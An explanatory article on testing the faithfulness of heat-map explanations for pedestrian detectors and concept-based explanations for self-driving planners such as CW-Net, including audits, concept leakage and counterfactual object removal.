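The deletion and insertion tests can disagree when the detector has more evidence than it needs. If either the head or the legs are enough to detect a pedestrian, restoring the head brings the detection back at once, but removing the head does little. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, D-RISE scored only slightly better than a map made from plain gradients on deletion (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better), but clearly better on insertion (0.56 against 0.46).

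The tester also has to choose which of the detector's outputs to measure. Gu and colleagues run both tests once on the class score and once on the IoU, which separates the evidence for "person" from the evidence for the position of the box.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that even very good deletion and insertion scores show only that the highlighted pixels control the detector's output. They don't show whether the detector internally processed the altered image in the same way as the original. This limitation matters most for search methods such as Visual Precision Search, which choose regions using nearly the same quantities that the tests measure, so some of their advantage may come from optimising for the tests.

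### Scrambling the detector

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a weight-randomisation check, which replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and keeps the image the same. The tester can randomise the whole network, one layer after another, or a single layer. Everything the model learned is in its weights, so a map that depends on what it learned should change. If the map still shows a clear outline of the pedestrian after the weights are randomised, the outline came from edges in the photograph.

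D-RISE passed when Petsiuk and colleagues ran this test, because the scrambled detector's maps were unintelligible. But a method that passes on one detector may not pass on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four gradient-based methods to three detectors and judged 15 detections by eye for each combination. They gave each combination up to seven points for changes that scrambling should cause, such as a loss of focus on the object. EfficientDet-D0 scored seven points with every method, and SSD scored five. Faster R-CNN scored five with two of the methods but only one point with the other two, because its maps had a checkerboard pattern caused by the network's structure. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method.

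The check is also easy to overrate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared it with an occlusion test on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation did badly when they scrambled the weights but clearly beat several other gradient methods when they hid parts of the image.

This is partly because noise does very well in the weight check. Testers usually measure how similar the maps are before and after scrambling, and two maps of random speckle have almost nothing in common. Testers also often scramble the later layers first, which leaves the earlier ones working. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, scrambled or not. A faithful map should then ignore the lake before and after scrambling, but the check counts that similarity against it. It is therefore reasonable to reject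 a map that hardly changes, but the check is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

### Different tests pick different winners

Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, put three methods through several tests at once. D-RISE was one. D-CLOSE also hides parts of the image, but it uses irregular segments of several sizes. G-CAME uses gradients and then fades out whatever lies far from the object with a bell-shaped mask. These are the results for the YOLOX detector on the COCO photographs:

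| | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| Share of map inside the box (higher is better) | 35% | 67% | 18% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.703 | 0.812 |
| Seconds per explanation | 70 | 0.4 | 99 |

In a comparison of three methods across two detectors and two datasets, which Nguyen and colleagues call a toy experiment, G-CAME always won the pointing game but had the worst deletion and insertion scores. Its bell-shaped mask probably explains much of this, since the mask concentrates the map's values around the object regardless of what evidence the detector used. D-CLOSE always had the best insertion score, and D-RISE beat it on deletion in one of the four combinations of detector and dataset. Three methods are too few for a general ranking, but an engineer who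 chose by the pointing game alone would have picked the method that did worst on the other two measures.

The disagreement goes deeper than boxes against pixels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which three measures of faithfulness each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Their model has four inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing input 1 alone costs 12 points. Removing input 2, 3 or 4 alone costs 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations each name two inputs as the most important:

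| Inputs named | Score with only these two | Score without these two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

Each of the three pairs is best by a different standard, and none of the results is a measurement error. The explanation that names inputs 1 and 2 also gives exactly how much the score falls when each input is removed alone, so it is the best choice if an explanation should predict the effect of single changes. Keeping only inputs 2 and 3 preserves more of the score than keeping either of the other pairs, so that pair is best by the insertion test. Removing inputs 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, so that pair is best by the deletion test.

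Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete. A heat map doesn't show whether its bright regions are meant to be necessary for the detection, sufficient for it, or a forecast of how much the score would change. They recommend choosing the measure according to the explanation's purpose, using as an example the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. By the same reasoning, an engineer who suspects that a detector depends on zebra crossings should give most weight to deletion. An investigator asking whether the visible half of a pedestrian behind a van was enough to detect her needs insertion.

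A developer could run every test and then find a purpose to suit the best result. Even within one test, a developer could pick the most favorable settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates that seemingly innocent changes to these settings can substantially alter the outcome, and proposes ranking explanation methods across many settings instead of one.

### An audit of 600 pedestrians

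Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs. But in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested heat maps on PIE and JAAD, two sets of pedestrian videos filmed from moving cars. The detector was YOLOv8s, with the same weights throughout. Florez-Zela took 300 correctly detected pedestrians from each dataset, 100 from each of the lowest, middle and highest thirds of confidence, and fixed those groups before making any maps. A confidence threshold of only 0.001 kept weak detections in the study.

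For each pedestrian, Florez-Zela cropped a region about three times as wide and three times as tall as the pedestrian's box. D-RISE then made a map from 2,000 random masks, and repeated this with five different sets of masks. The deletion test blacked out the highest-scored pixels in 25 steps and recorded the score of the best remaining "person" detection, calculated as its IoU with the original box times its confidence. The paper gives the largest share of the crop removed as half in its text and 0.3 in its list of settings. Both are well over the share that the pedestrian's box occupies, which is roughly one ninth.

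In the first results, the average deletion area in PIE rose from 0.083 for the least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident third. In JAAD it rose from 0.039 to 0.161. Since a smaller area should mean a more faithful map, the least confident detections appear, strangely, to have the best explanations.

#### Why weak detections seem better explained

Suppose one detection starts at 0.9 and another at 0.3, and both fall in a straight line to zero as the test removes pixels. The area under each line is a triangle:

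½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and ½ × 0.3 = 0.15

The maps did equally well, because each detection had lost half its strength at the halfway point. The weak detection has a third of the area only because it started with less strength, and this makes its map look three times as faithful.

Florez-Zela's data show the same effect. The rank correlation between the deletion area and the strength of the detection in the crop before any deletion was 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE. (A value of 1 would mean that both put the pedestrians in exactly the same order.) The correlation was similar, at 0.74, for maps from EigenCAM, the method that ignores which object it is explaining. So the problem seems to lie in the deletion test rather than in D-RISE.

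One fix is to divide each area by its starting value, which gives 0.5 for both detections in the example. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a deletion measure for detectors that similarly divides by the original confidence. But the divided score is unreliable for very weak detections. Suppose a detection starts at 0.02 and falls in a straight line, giving an area of 0.01 and a divided score of 0.5. If small fluctuations in the detector's output raise the curve by 0.01 on average, the divided score becomes 1.0, as if removing the pedestrian had made no difference. The same fluctuations move the score of the 0.9 detection only from 0.50 to 0.51. If the detector doesn't find the pedestrian in the crop at all, the starting value is zero and the division is impossible.

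This happens in practice because the detector processes the crop at a different scale from the full frame, and may barely detect in the crop what it found in the full frame. The weakest detections in the audit had an average starting strength of 0.089 in PIE and 0.059 in JAAD. Florez-Zela kept the divided score only as a secondary check.

#### What remained after matching

The main analysis instead compared PIE pedestrians only with JAAD pedestrians of similar starting strength:

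| Starting strength | PIE area minus JAAD area | Pedestrians (PIE / JAAD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.005 | 30 / 76 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.034 | 47 / 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.043 | 69 / 61 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.048 | 122 / 81 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.011 | 32 / 42 |

In the three central groups, D-RISE's maps were less faithful on PIE, and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If one picks a pedestrian at random from each dataset within one of these groups, the PIE pedestrian has the larger area roughly 70% of the time. The gaps are moderate, at about 11%, 8% and 7% of the average starting strength. The two outer groups showed no clear difference, but they have fewer pedestrians in at least one dataset and less room for the areas to differ.

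The same detector and explanation method can thus give maps of different quality on different roads. The difference may come from the pedestrians' size, how much of them is hidden, or the lighting, but the audit had too few pedestrians in each category to separate these causes. It also tested only one detector and replaced removed pixels only with black. EigenCAM's maps showed no significant gap between the datasets in any group.

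D-RISE did far better than EigenCAM overall on the deletion test, with an average area of 0.112 against 0.350, or about 22% against 69% of the average starting strength. But the test favors D-RISE, which builds its maps by blacking out parts of the crop and recording the same match score that the test uses. EigenCAM would probably still do worse on a different test because its maps aren't specific to one object, though the gap could be smaller.

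### The trouble with blacked-out pixels

A deletion test on our pedestrian produces pictures of a street with blacked-out patches, and the detector's training data contained few if any pictures like them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general objection that a model is only extrapolating when its input is far from the kind of data it learned from. The match may fall because the test removed real evidence or because hard black edges disrupt the detector, and the curve can look the same in both cases.

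*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much artificial pixels can distort a deletion test. The study tested a model that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, removing regions in random order gave an area of 0.355, and removing them in the order given by the heat maps gave 0.346 to 0.358, so the test barely distinguished the maps from random order. The team then blocked the same patches inside the model, which its transformer design allows, so that no artificial pixels entered the calculation. Random order now gave 0.512 and the two best heat-map methods gave 0.336. The black patches were darker than anything in the scans, whereas street photographs contain plenty of black pixels, so the distortion in a driving test may be milder.

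Changing the replacement pixels can also reverse a ranking. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested three methods on image classifiers. Integrated gradients came first when they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, but last when they used an image generator. They also found that the same fill can disrupt some models more than others. One classifier recognised images with many plain-coloured patches quite confidently, while another of the same design, trained differently, did not. A person can't judge by eye which fill will disturb a particular detector.

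Their remedy is to run the deletion test twice, once removing the most important regions first and once removing the least important first, and to measure the gap between the two curves. A disruptive fill lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. With this measure, the rankings agreed across 40 ways of hiding regions. Detection strength still affects the result because the gap can hardly be larger than the starting value, so weak detections would now look worse explained instead of better.

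*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed making the holes familiar by removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images too, then training new models on those images. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels carried information that the model needed. Retraining takes extra computation, and it tests the new models, while an investigator needs to know about the one that was in the car. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that a heat map's blurriness biases its score.

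Inpainting keeps the original detector and fills each hole with plausible scenery, such as more pavement where the pedestrian stood. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps the pictures closer to natural ones than masking or blurring does. But inpainting can restore the object that was removed. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (2026), slivers of some rose hips remained at the edge of the hole, and the inpainting model used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the hole by a few pixels solved the problem. On a street, a leftover shoe might bring back a whole pedestrian, and the tester would wrongly conclude that her body hadn't mattered to the detector. Testers also have to check the inpainting model itself.

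The easiest check is a matched control, a second deletion test that does similar damage to parts of the image the map did not highlight. If both tests weaken the detection equally, the highlighted areas matter no more to the detector than the others. The deleted areas have to be similar in shape, because deleting scattered pixels disrupts an image differently from deleting one solid block. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the score falls partly because the deleted pixels are isolated and partly because of the information they carry. Random speckle is therefore a poor control for a smooth map. The same map shifted sideways, or one made for another pedestrian of the same size, is fairer. Such controls are not yet routine. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the available toolkits standardise the measures but not the controls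 or the statistics.

### Checks an auditor could run

Most of these checks need only saved frames and a working copy of the detector. The third requires access to the detector's weights, and the last requires training a new copy.

1. Write down the question and the settings before making any maps. These include the software version, the choice between deletion and insertion, the replacement pixels, the number of steps and the groups to compare.
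2. Make each map several times with different random masks. If the bright regions move, use more masks before going any further.
3. Scramble the detector's weights. Reject the map if it hardly changes.
4. Compare the map with the maps of other objects in the same frame, and with EigenCAM's. If they look alike, the map is not specific to the pedestrian.
5. Run deletion and insertion with at least two kinds of replacement pixels, for example black and inpainting with a widened hole. If the methods change places, report that instead of picking one result.
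6. Repeat the tests with a shifted copy of the map and with a plain bright spot in the centre of the box. A map that can't beat the bright spot adds nothing to what the box already shows.
7. Report the starting strength of every detection, and compare only detections of similar strength. Treat very weak ones separately, because neither the raw area nor the divided score is reliable for them.
8. Repeat the audit for each kind of road, camera and weather in which people will rely on the maps.
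9. Try the method on a case with a known answer. Train a copy of the detector on images with a planted cue, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with hydrants and stop signs, confirm that the copy responds to the cue, and see whether the maps find it. If they miss it there, an auditor has little reason to trust them to reveal a dependence on zebra crossings.

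## Can a car be built to act on the reasons it states?

Heat maps need so much checking because nothing guarantees that they match what the detector did. Engineers can instead make the reason a step in the decision. In a *concept bottleneck*, the model first computes values for a set of human-readable concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and then decides from those values alone.

Take our pedestrian again. Suppose a very simple planner computes two concepts, "person in lane" and "stopped vehicle ahead", each between 0 and 1. It brakes if this score is above zero:

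score = 3 × (person in lane) + 2 × (stopped vehicle ahead) − 1

With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the two values might be 0.8 and 0.1. The score is then 2.4 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.6, and the car brakes. If an engineer sets "person in lane" to 0 and recalculates, the score drops to −0.8 and the car drives on, so the decision to brake depended on that concept. Researchers call such a change an *intervention*, and it doesn't require blacking out any pixels.

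MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which applies this idea to a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

### How CW-Net works

Kenny and colleagues started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It doesn't process camera images. Its input is a description of the scene from the perception system, with the road users, the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

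1. A trajectory generator proposes several candidate paths.
2. An encoder turns each path, combined with the scene, into a list of numbers, *z*.
3. A reward layer, *R*, turns that list into one score, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.
4. The planner picks the path with the highest score.

CW-Net changes only the third step. It replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier, *C*, followed by a new reward layer, *R*′:

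original planner: score = *R*(*z*)

CW-Net: score = *R*′(*C*(*z*))

The classifier turns the list of numbers into a percentage for each concept, and the new reward layer receives only those percentages. Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the network so that training could not alter it, and the generator therefore proposes the same paths as before.

They trained the two new layers together on data that contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The concept percentages had to match labels for the type of scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the path scores had to favor whichever path the original planner had chosen. CW-Net therefore learns to imitate the original planner's mistakes as well as its good decisions, which is what an engineer looking for those mistakes needs. But because CW-Net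 has a new last step, its concepts explain the original planner only as far as the two agree.

### It drives well but often names the scene wrongly

In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. Tomov (2026), a Motional researcher who worked on CW-Net, gives the same figure for the *Nature* version in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan contest but somewhat weak at starting from a standstill.

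The classifier did much worse on the concepts. In the preprint's tests on new data, it found 77% of the labelled concepts (its recall), but only 23% of the concepts it reported matched the labels (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31. Some of these errors may come from the labels. A car can be close to one vehicle while approaching another, and if the label mentions only one, a sensible answer can count as wrong. Even so, a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen shouldn't assume there is a stopped vehicle.

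A wrong concept can still be the real reason for a decision. If the planner brakes because it wrongly detects a queue of traffic on an empty road, then "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains the braking even though no vehicle is there. Something similar happened in one of the road tests.

### Three road tests

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a self-driving car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver supervised, and an engineer and a researcher were also on board. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the percentage for each concept.

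At one spot, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. But the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell and the car began to move. This fits the explanation on the screen better than the driver's, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

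In that test, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run in parallel with the decision and do not control it. The "close to another vehicle" value could rise and fall with the car's behaviour, but it couldn't have caused the stop. The test shows that a concept display can give a driver a better theory of how the car behaves, but it isn't an example of a car acting on its stated reason.

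In another place, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, with no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept value and speed curves were nearly the same as before. Kenny and colleagues aligned the two runs in time and measured a distance of 1.12 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

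Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it. Some other feature of that location presumably activated the concept, but the test did not identify it. The test also did not directly check whether the concept caused the stop. To check this, an engineer could replay the recorded scene, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, and see whether the planner chooses a path that keeps the car moving.

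The last test involved a cyclist. The driver approached under manual control, then switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

That caution was justified. The team later found that the detector had picked up the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person. The car's rule-based backup system had overruled the planner and braked. (MIT News describes the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist, which is easy to misread as a failure of the detector.)

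The low percentage was weaker evidence than this outcome suggests. In the preprint's classification results, the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00, meaning it had not correctly identified any labelled cyclist scenes, so a reading below 1% was to be expected near any cyclist. The driver could learn little from it about this particular encounter, but it was a sign of a general problem. Kenny and colleagues mention two possible causes, too few training scenes with cyclists or an ineffective training formula, and the missing input would also explain it. Nobody can tell from a low percentage alone whether the planner ignores cyclists or the concept classifier has failed to learn to recognise them. An engineer could have spotted the problem in the table of results before anyone drove towards a cyclist.

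### What the online study measured

Three incidents with a safety driver are too few to show that the explanations help people in general, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. The study simulated the main events of each road test and put participants in the driver's position. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, while a control group saw a generic one of similar complexity. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, incorrect theory. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

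The effect is large, but the study measured only whether people gave up a wrong theory after seeing a specific alternative. It didn't measure whether they could predict the car's next move, react in time or drive more safely. It also used only situations in which the explanation had pointed the driver in a useful direction. At a precision of 23%, many of the concepts a driver sees wouldn't fit the road, and the study didn't test how people respond to those.

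The experiment also could not separate the effect of a faithful explanation from that of a merely plausible one. Telling people that the car stopped because of parked vehicles would probably weaken their belief in the drop-off zone even if someone had made the explanation up. A third group given a specific but false explanation would have helped tell these effects apart.

The *Nature* version tested prediction more directly. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one of its studies involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed results from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. This is closer to what a safety driver needs, but the larger study used public-road recordings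 made while a person was driving the car, so the concepts weren't controlling it. The Rundown also reports that the developers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

### How much of the decision do the concepts explain?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final scores depend on the concepts alone. This is an advantage over a heat map or a language model's description of its own driving. But the concepts don't account for every time the car brakes. In the cyclist test that Tomov describes, the car braked because of the backup system, although Tomov writes in the same article, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it".

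The concepts explain one layer of one component. They can't reveal that the detector missed a pedestrian or explain what the trajectory generator does. If the generator never proposes a path around a parked van, the concepts can explain only why the planner preferred one of the other paths. Kenny and colleagues left a fourth situation out of their account because its real cause turned out to be the trajectory generator.

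Even within the planner, Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but not why the scenes count as similar. In the cone test, it could not explain why an empty stretch of road looked like a stopped vehicle, because the answer lies in the frozen encoder, which is as hard to interpret as before. An earlier design from the same line of work compared scenes with specific examples, which an engineer could at least inspect. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two designs.

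Besides the detector's records, an investigator would therefore need the list of candidate paths and a record of whether the backup system stepped in.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Another problem is that the reward layer receives numbers, and the names are only labels that people attach to them.

In the simple planner, the model may learn during training to output 0.9 for "person in lane" when the road is wet and 0.8 when it is dry, because the decision step can then brake earlier in the wet. Both values count as a correct "yes", and a driver sees the same words on the screen, but the number now also indicates whether the road is wet. This is called *concept leakage*, which means that a concept's value contains information that its label does not.

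Leakage can improve a model's predictions even when the concepts should be useless. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of predicting whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "4" and "5", in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both concepts is always "no", so they shouldn't help, yet a model can still do better when it uses their exact values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested concepts deliberately chosen to be irrelevant to the answer. A model that used their exact values was highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the values were only yes or no.

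Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(predicted concept; answer) > *I*(true concept; answer)

One of their test problems has two concepts, and the answer is "yes" if either is present. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. The answer is then "yes" three times out of four, and learning it provides 0.81 bits of information. Knowing the true value of the first concept provides only 0.31 of those bits, because the answer still depends on the second concept when the first is absent. If the model's value for the first concept reveals the answer completely, it provides all 0.81 bits, and the extra 0.50 bits are leakage.

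Parisini and colleagues saw this kind of leakage when they trained a model to predict both the concepts and the answer but gave the concepts very little weight. The model's values for the first concept then looked more like the answer than the concept.

### Does CW-Net leak?

Leakage is likely in CW-Net because it expresses concepts as percentages rather than as yes or no, and because it trains the concepts and the choice of path at the same time. Parisini and colleagues identify an incomplete list of concepts as another cause of leakage, and no list of scenario types is likely to cover everything that matters in traffic.

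CW-Net's formula gives a stronger reason to suspect that its concepts describe more than the scene. CW-Net computes the concept percentages separately for each candidate path and scores the path from those percentages alone, so two paths with identical percentages get identical scores. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped van, and the planner has to choose between braking and continuing. If "approaching stopped vehicle" described only the scene, it would have the same value for both paths, since the van is there either way, and the planner couldn't use it to choose between them.

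Suppose instead that the value is 72% for the braking path and 64% for the other, that the remaining concepts are equal, and that the reward layer prefers the higher value. The planner brakes, and the screen shows 72%. The driver thinks this number describes the van, but the planner braked because of the eight-point difference between the two values, which must reflect something about the paths.

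For some concepts this is reasonable, since one path may pass closer to a cyclist than another. But the training labels describe types of scenario. If a label is the same for every path in a scene, it contains no information about which path to choose. Anything the concept values contribute to that choice would then be leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition.

The test results also fit this explanation. A planner that names scenes with 23% precision still drives within 1% of the original, which would be surprising if it relied only on what the names mean. But there are other possible explanations. The frozen trajectory generator may propose mostly good paths, so even a crude choice among them works. The percentages may also rank scenes sensibly while the cut-off for reporting a concept is too low. The driving and classification scores don't show which explanation is right.

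Engineers could learn more by rounding every concept to yes or no and rerunning the simulations. If the car then drives much worse, the planner was relying on finer differences than the concept names convey. Engineers could also correct the concepts by hand. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can make a leaky model less accurate, because the correct value overwrites extra information the model had stored there. If setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to its true value made the planner choose worse paths, that would be a clear warning sign of leakage.

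### Can leakage be removed, and should it be?

Rounding helps only partly. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if its concepts are yes-or-no values and its two parts are trained separately. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training target in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The usual target requires each value to reveal its concept but doesn't prevent it from revealing other things. In principle, one value could encode the entire input and still meet the target. For yes-or-no concepts, they add a penalty that pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A person in the lane would then have to produce nearly the same value whether the road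 is wet or dry.

If CW-Net's labels are the same for every path, this penalty would also remove the differences the planner needs. The concepts would have to describe the paths themselves, for example "stops before the vehicle ahead" or "passes within a metre of the cyclist". Those names would also be more useful to a safety driver, because they describe what the car is about to do.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage. A list of concepts is almost never complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will make avoidable mistakes. In one experiment, a model without leakage that used only 22 concepts identified bird species correctly 48% of the time. A model that could also use 500 unnamed values was right 73% of the time and recognised the 22 concepts about equally well.

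The leaky model also still used the named concepts. Its training had penalised wrong answers given after all the named concepts were set to their true values, which encouraged it to rely on them. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the leaky and non-leaky models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two copies of the non-leaky model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the named concepts, so that a person can change a concept without disturbing the rest.

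This argument has some force in driving. If a kangaroo is in the road and the list of concepts doesn't include animals, a planner restricted to the list may not brake. A leaky planner could brake, but the screen might show "approaching stopped vehicle". A passenger would probably accept that, but an investigator would find it harder to accept because the record would contain a false reason for a correct decision.

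Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if the explanation has to account for the right answer. But an investigator wants to know what produced the model's answer, right or wrong, and in a model without leakage the named concepts fully determine that answer. Although the bird experiment shows that the two models used similar concepts on average, it can't show that the 500 unnamed values were unimportant in the particular case an investigator is working on.

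*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled, but argues that leakage from one concept into another is always undesirable. For example, if a car's "stopped vehicle" value also rose for cyclists, a driver would look for the wrong hazard. It would be more honest to keep the extra information in a separate, visible channel labelled "other", because a high value there would at least warn the driver that the named concepts don't account for the decision.

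A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero on both of Parisini and colleagues' measures because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if changing the concepts also changes the decision. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests of leakage. One shuffles the concepts, which should bring accuracy down to chance, and the other replaces the model's predicted concept values with the true ones. One existing type of concept model leaked strongly because its decision step used the exact concept values, as CW-Net's does. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, but the tests used everyday image datasets rather than driving data.

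Developers who don't want to restrict the planner can look for concepts inside it instead. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. People can then interpret the patterns, and the method estimates how much each contributed to a candidate path's score. No one has to list the concepts in advance, so the method could reveal one that nobody thought to name. But this explanation is also added afterwards, and someone has to check that the pattern means what its name suggests and that it affected the path. The paper shows that changing selected concepts can improve driving without retraining, which is some evidence that they affect what the car does.

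## What does adding or removing an object show about the reason?

Kenny and colleagues took away the traffic cone and the car still stopped in the same place, which showed that the stop didn't depend on the cone. This test took only a second drive, with no heat map or list of concepts. Image-editing tools now let researchers make the same comparison on recorded scenes, without putting anyone in front of a car.

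### The logic of a counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a scene that differ only in the object or feature under test. The tester runs the same model on both and holds everything else fixed, including the car's recent speed and any random numbers the model draws. Any difference between the outputs is then an effect of the object:

effect of the object = output with the object − output without it

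The tester can use a pair to address each of the three "why" questions by choosing which output to compare. Erasing our pedestrian from the lane should remove her box, her hazard label and the planned braking of 3.2 m/s². In the earlier example with a red light just beyond her, erasing her would remove the box but not the braking, so she wasn't necessary for the braking. She might still have been sufficient, which the tester can check by putting her on the same street with a green light and seeing whether the car brakes.

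### Finding the risk object by elimination

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, define a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour. They trained a model on recorded drives to predict "go" or "stop" from about a second of video, with "stop" also covering yielding and swerving. When the model predicts "stop", their method removes one vehicle or pedestrian at a time, fills the gap, and runs the model again. The object whose removal produces the highest "go" score is the risk object. For example, if the "go" score is 0.2 for the full scene, 0.25 without a parked van and 0.8 without the pedestrian, the method picks the pedestrian.

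The model learns only from what the driver did, so nobody has to mark the risk objects in the training data. Li and colleagues also trained it on "go" scenes with a random object removed, assuming that a driver who ignored an object would also have driven on if it weren't there. They couldn't make the reverse assumption for "stop" scenes, because a driver waiting behind another car at a red light would still wait if that car vanished.

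In tests, the method picked the object that annotators had marked as the cause 81% of the time in congestion, 43% for crossing vehicles, 40% for parked vehicles and 27% for crossing pedestrians. Random choice scored between 6% and 15%. These figures are averages over strict thresholds for box position, and at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 the pedestrian figure rises to 36%. As in the pointing game, an answer that is faithful to the model can count as an error, because the annotators were explaining the human driver's behavior, while removing an object tests its effect on the model.

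Removing one object at a time also fails when several objects are each enough to make the driver stop. If a group of people is crossing, the driver would stop even without one of them, so removing any one person should leave the "go" score low. In one such scene, Li and colleagues' method gave a high score for every person. They suspected that its way of filling the gap also made the people nearby harder for the model to detect, and the scores fell when they used a separate inpainting step. Even these better scores are easy to misread, because no single pedestrian seems to matter. The tester has to remove the whole group to see its effect, and with ten objects in view there are 1,023 possible groups.

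*DROID* (2021), a follow-up, redesigned the driver model but kept the driver's response as the only training signal.

### Erasing pedestrians from real streets

Newer studies apply the same idea to models that plan a path. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six released driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. They used inpainting to erase a pedestrian near the car's path from real camera frames. They also made a version of each frame that kept the pedestrian but looked like night. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 90% of the night versions and 8.5% of the frames with the pedestrian erased.

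Their measure of *hazard sensitivity* (HS) uses only cases that call for a reaction, meaning that the plan made without the pedestrian passes within a metre of her. It compares four properties of the two plans:

HS = ¼ [Δ*A* + Δ*C* + Δ*T* + tanh(Δ*S*)]

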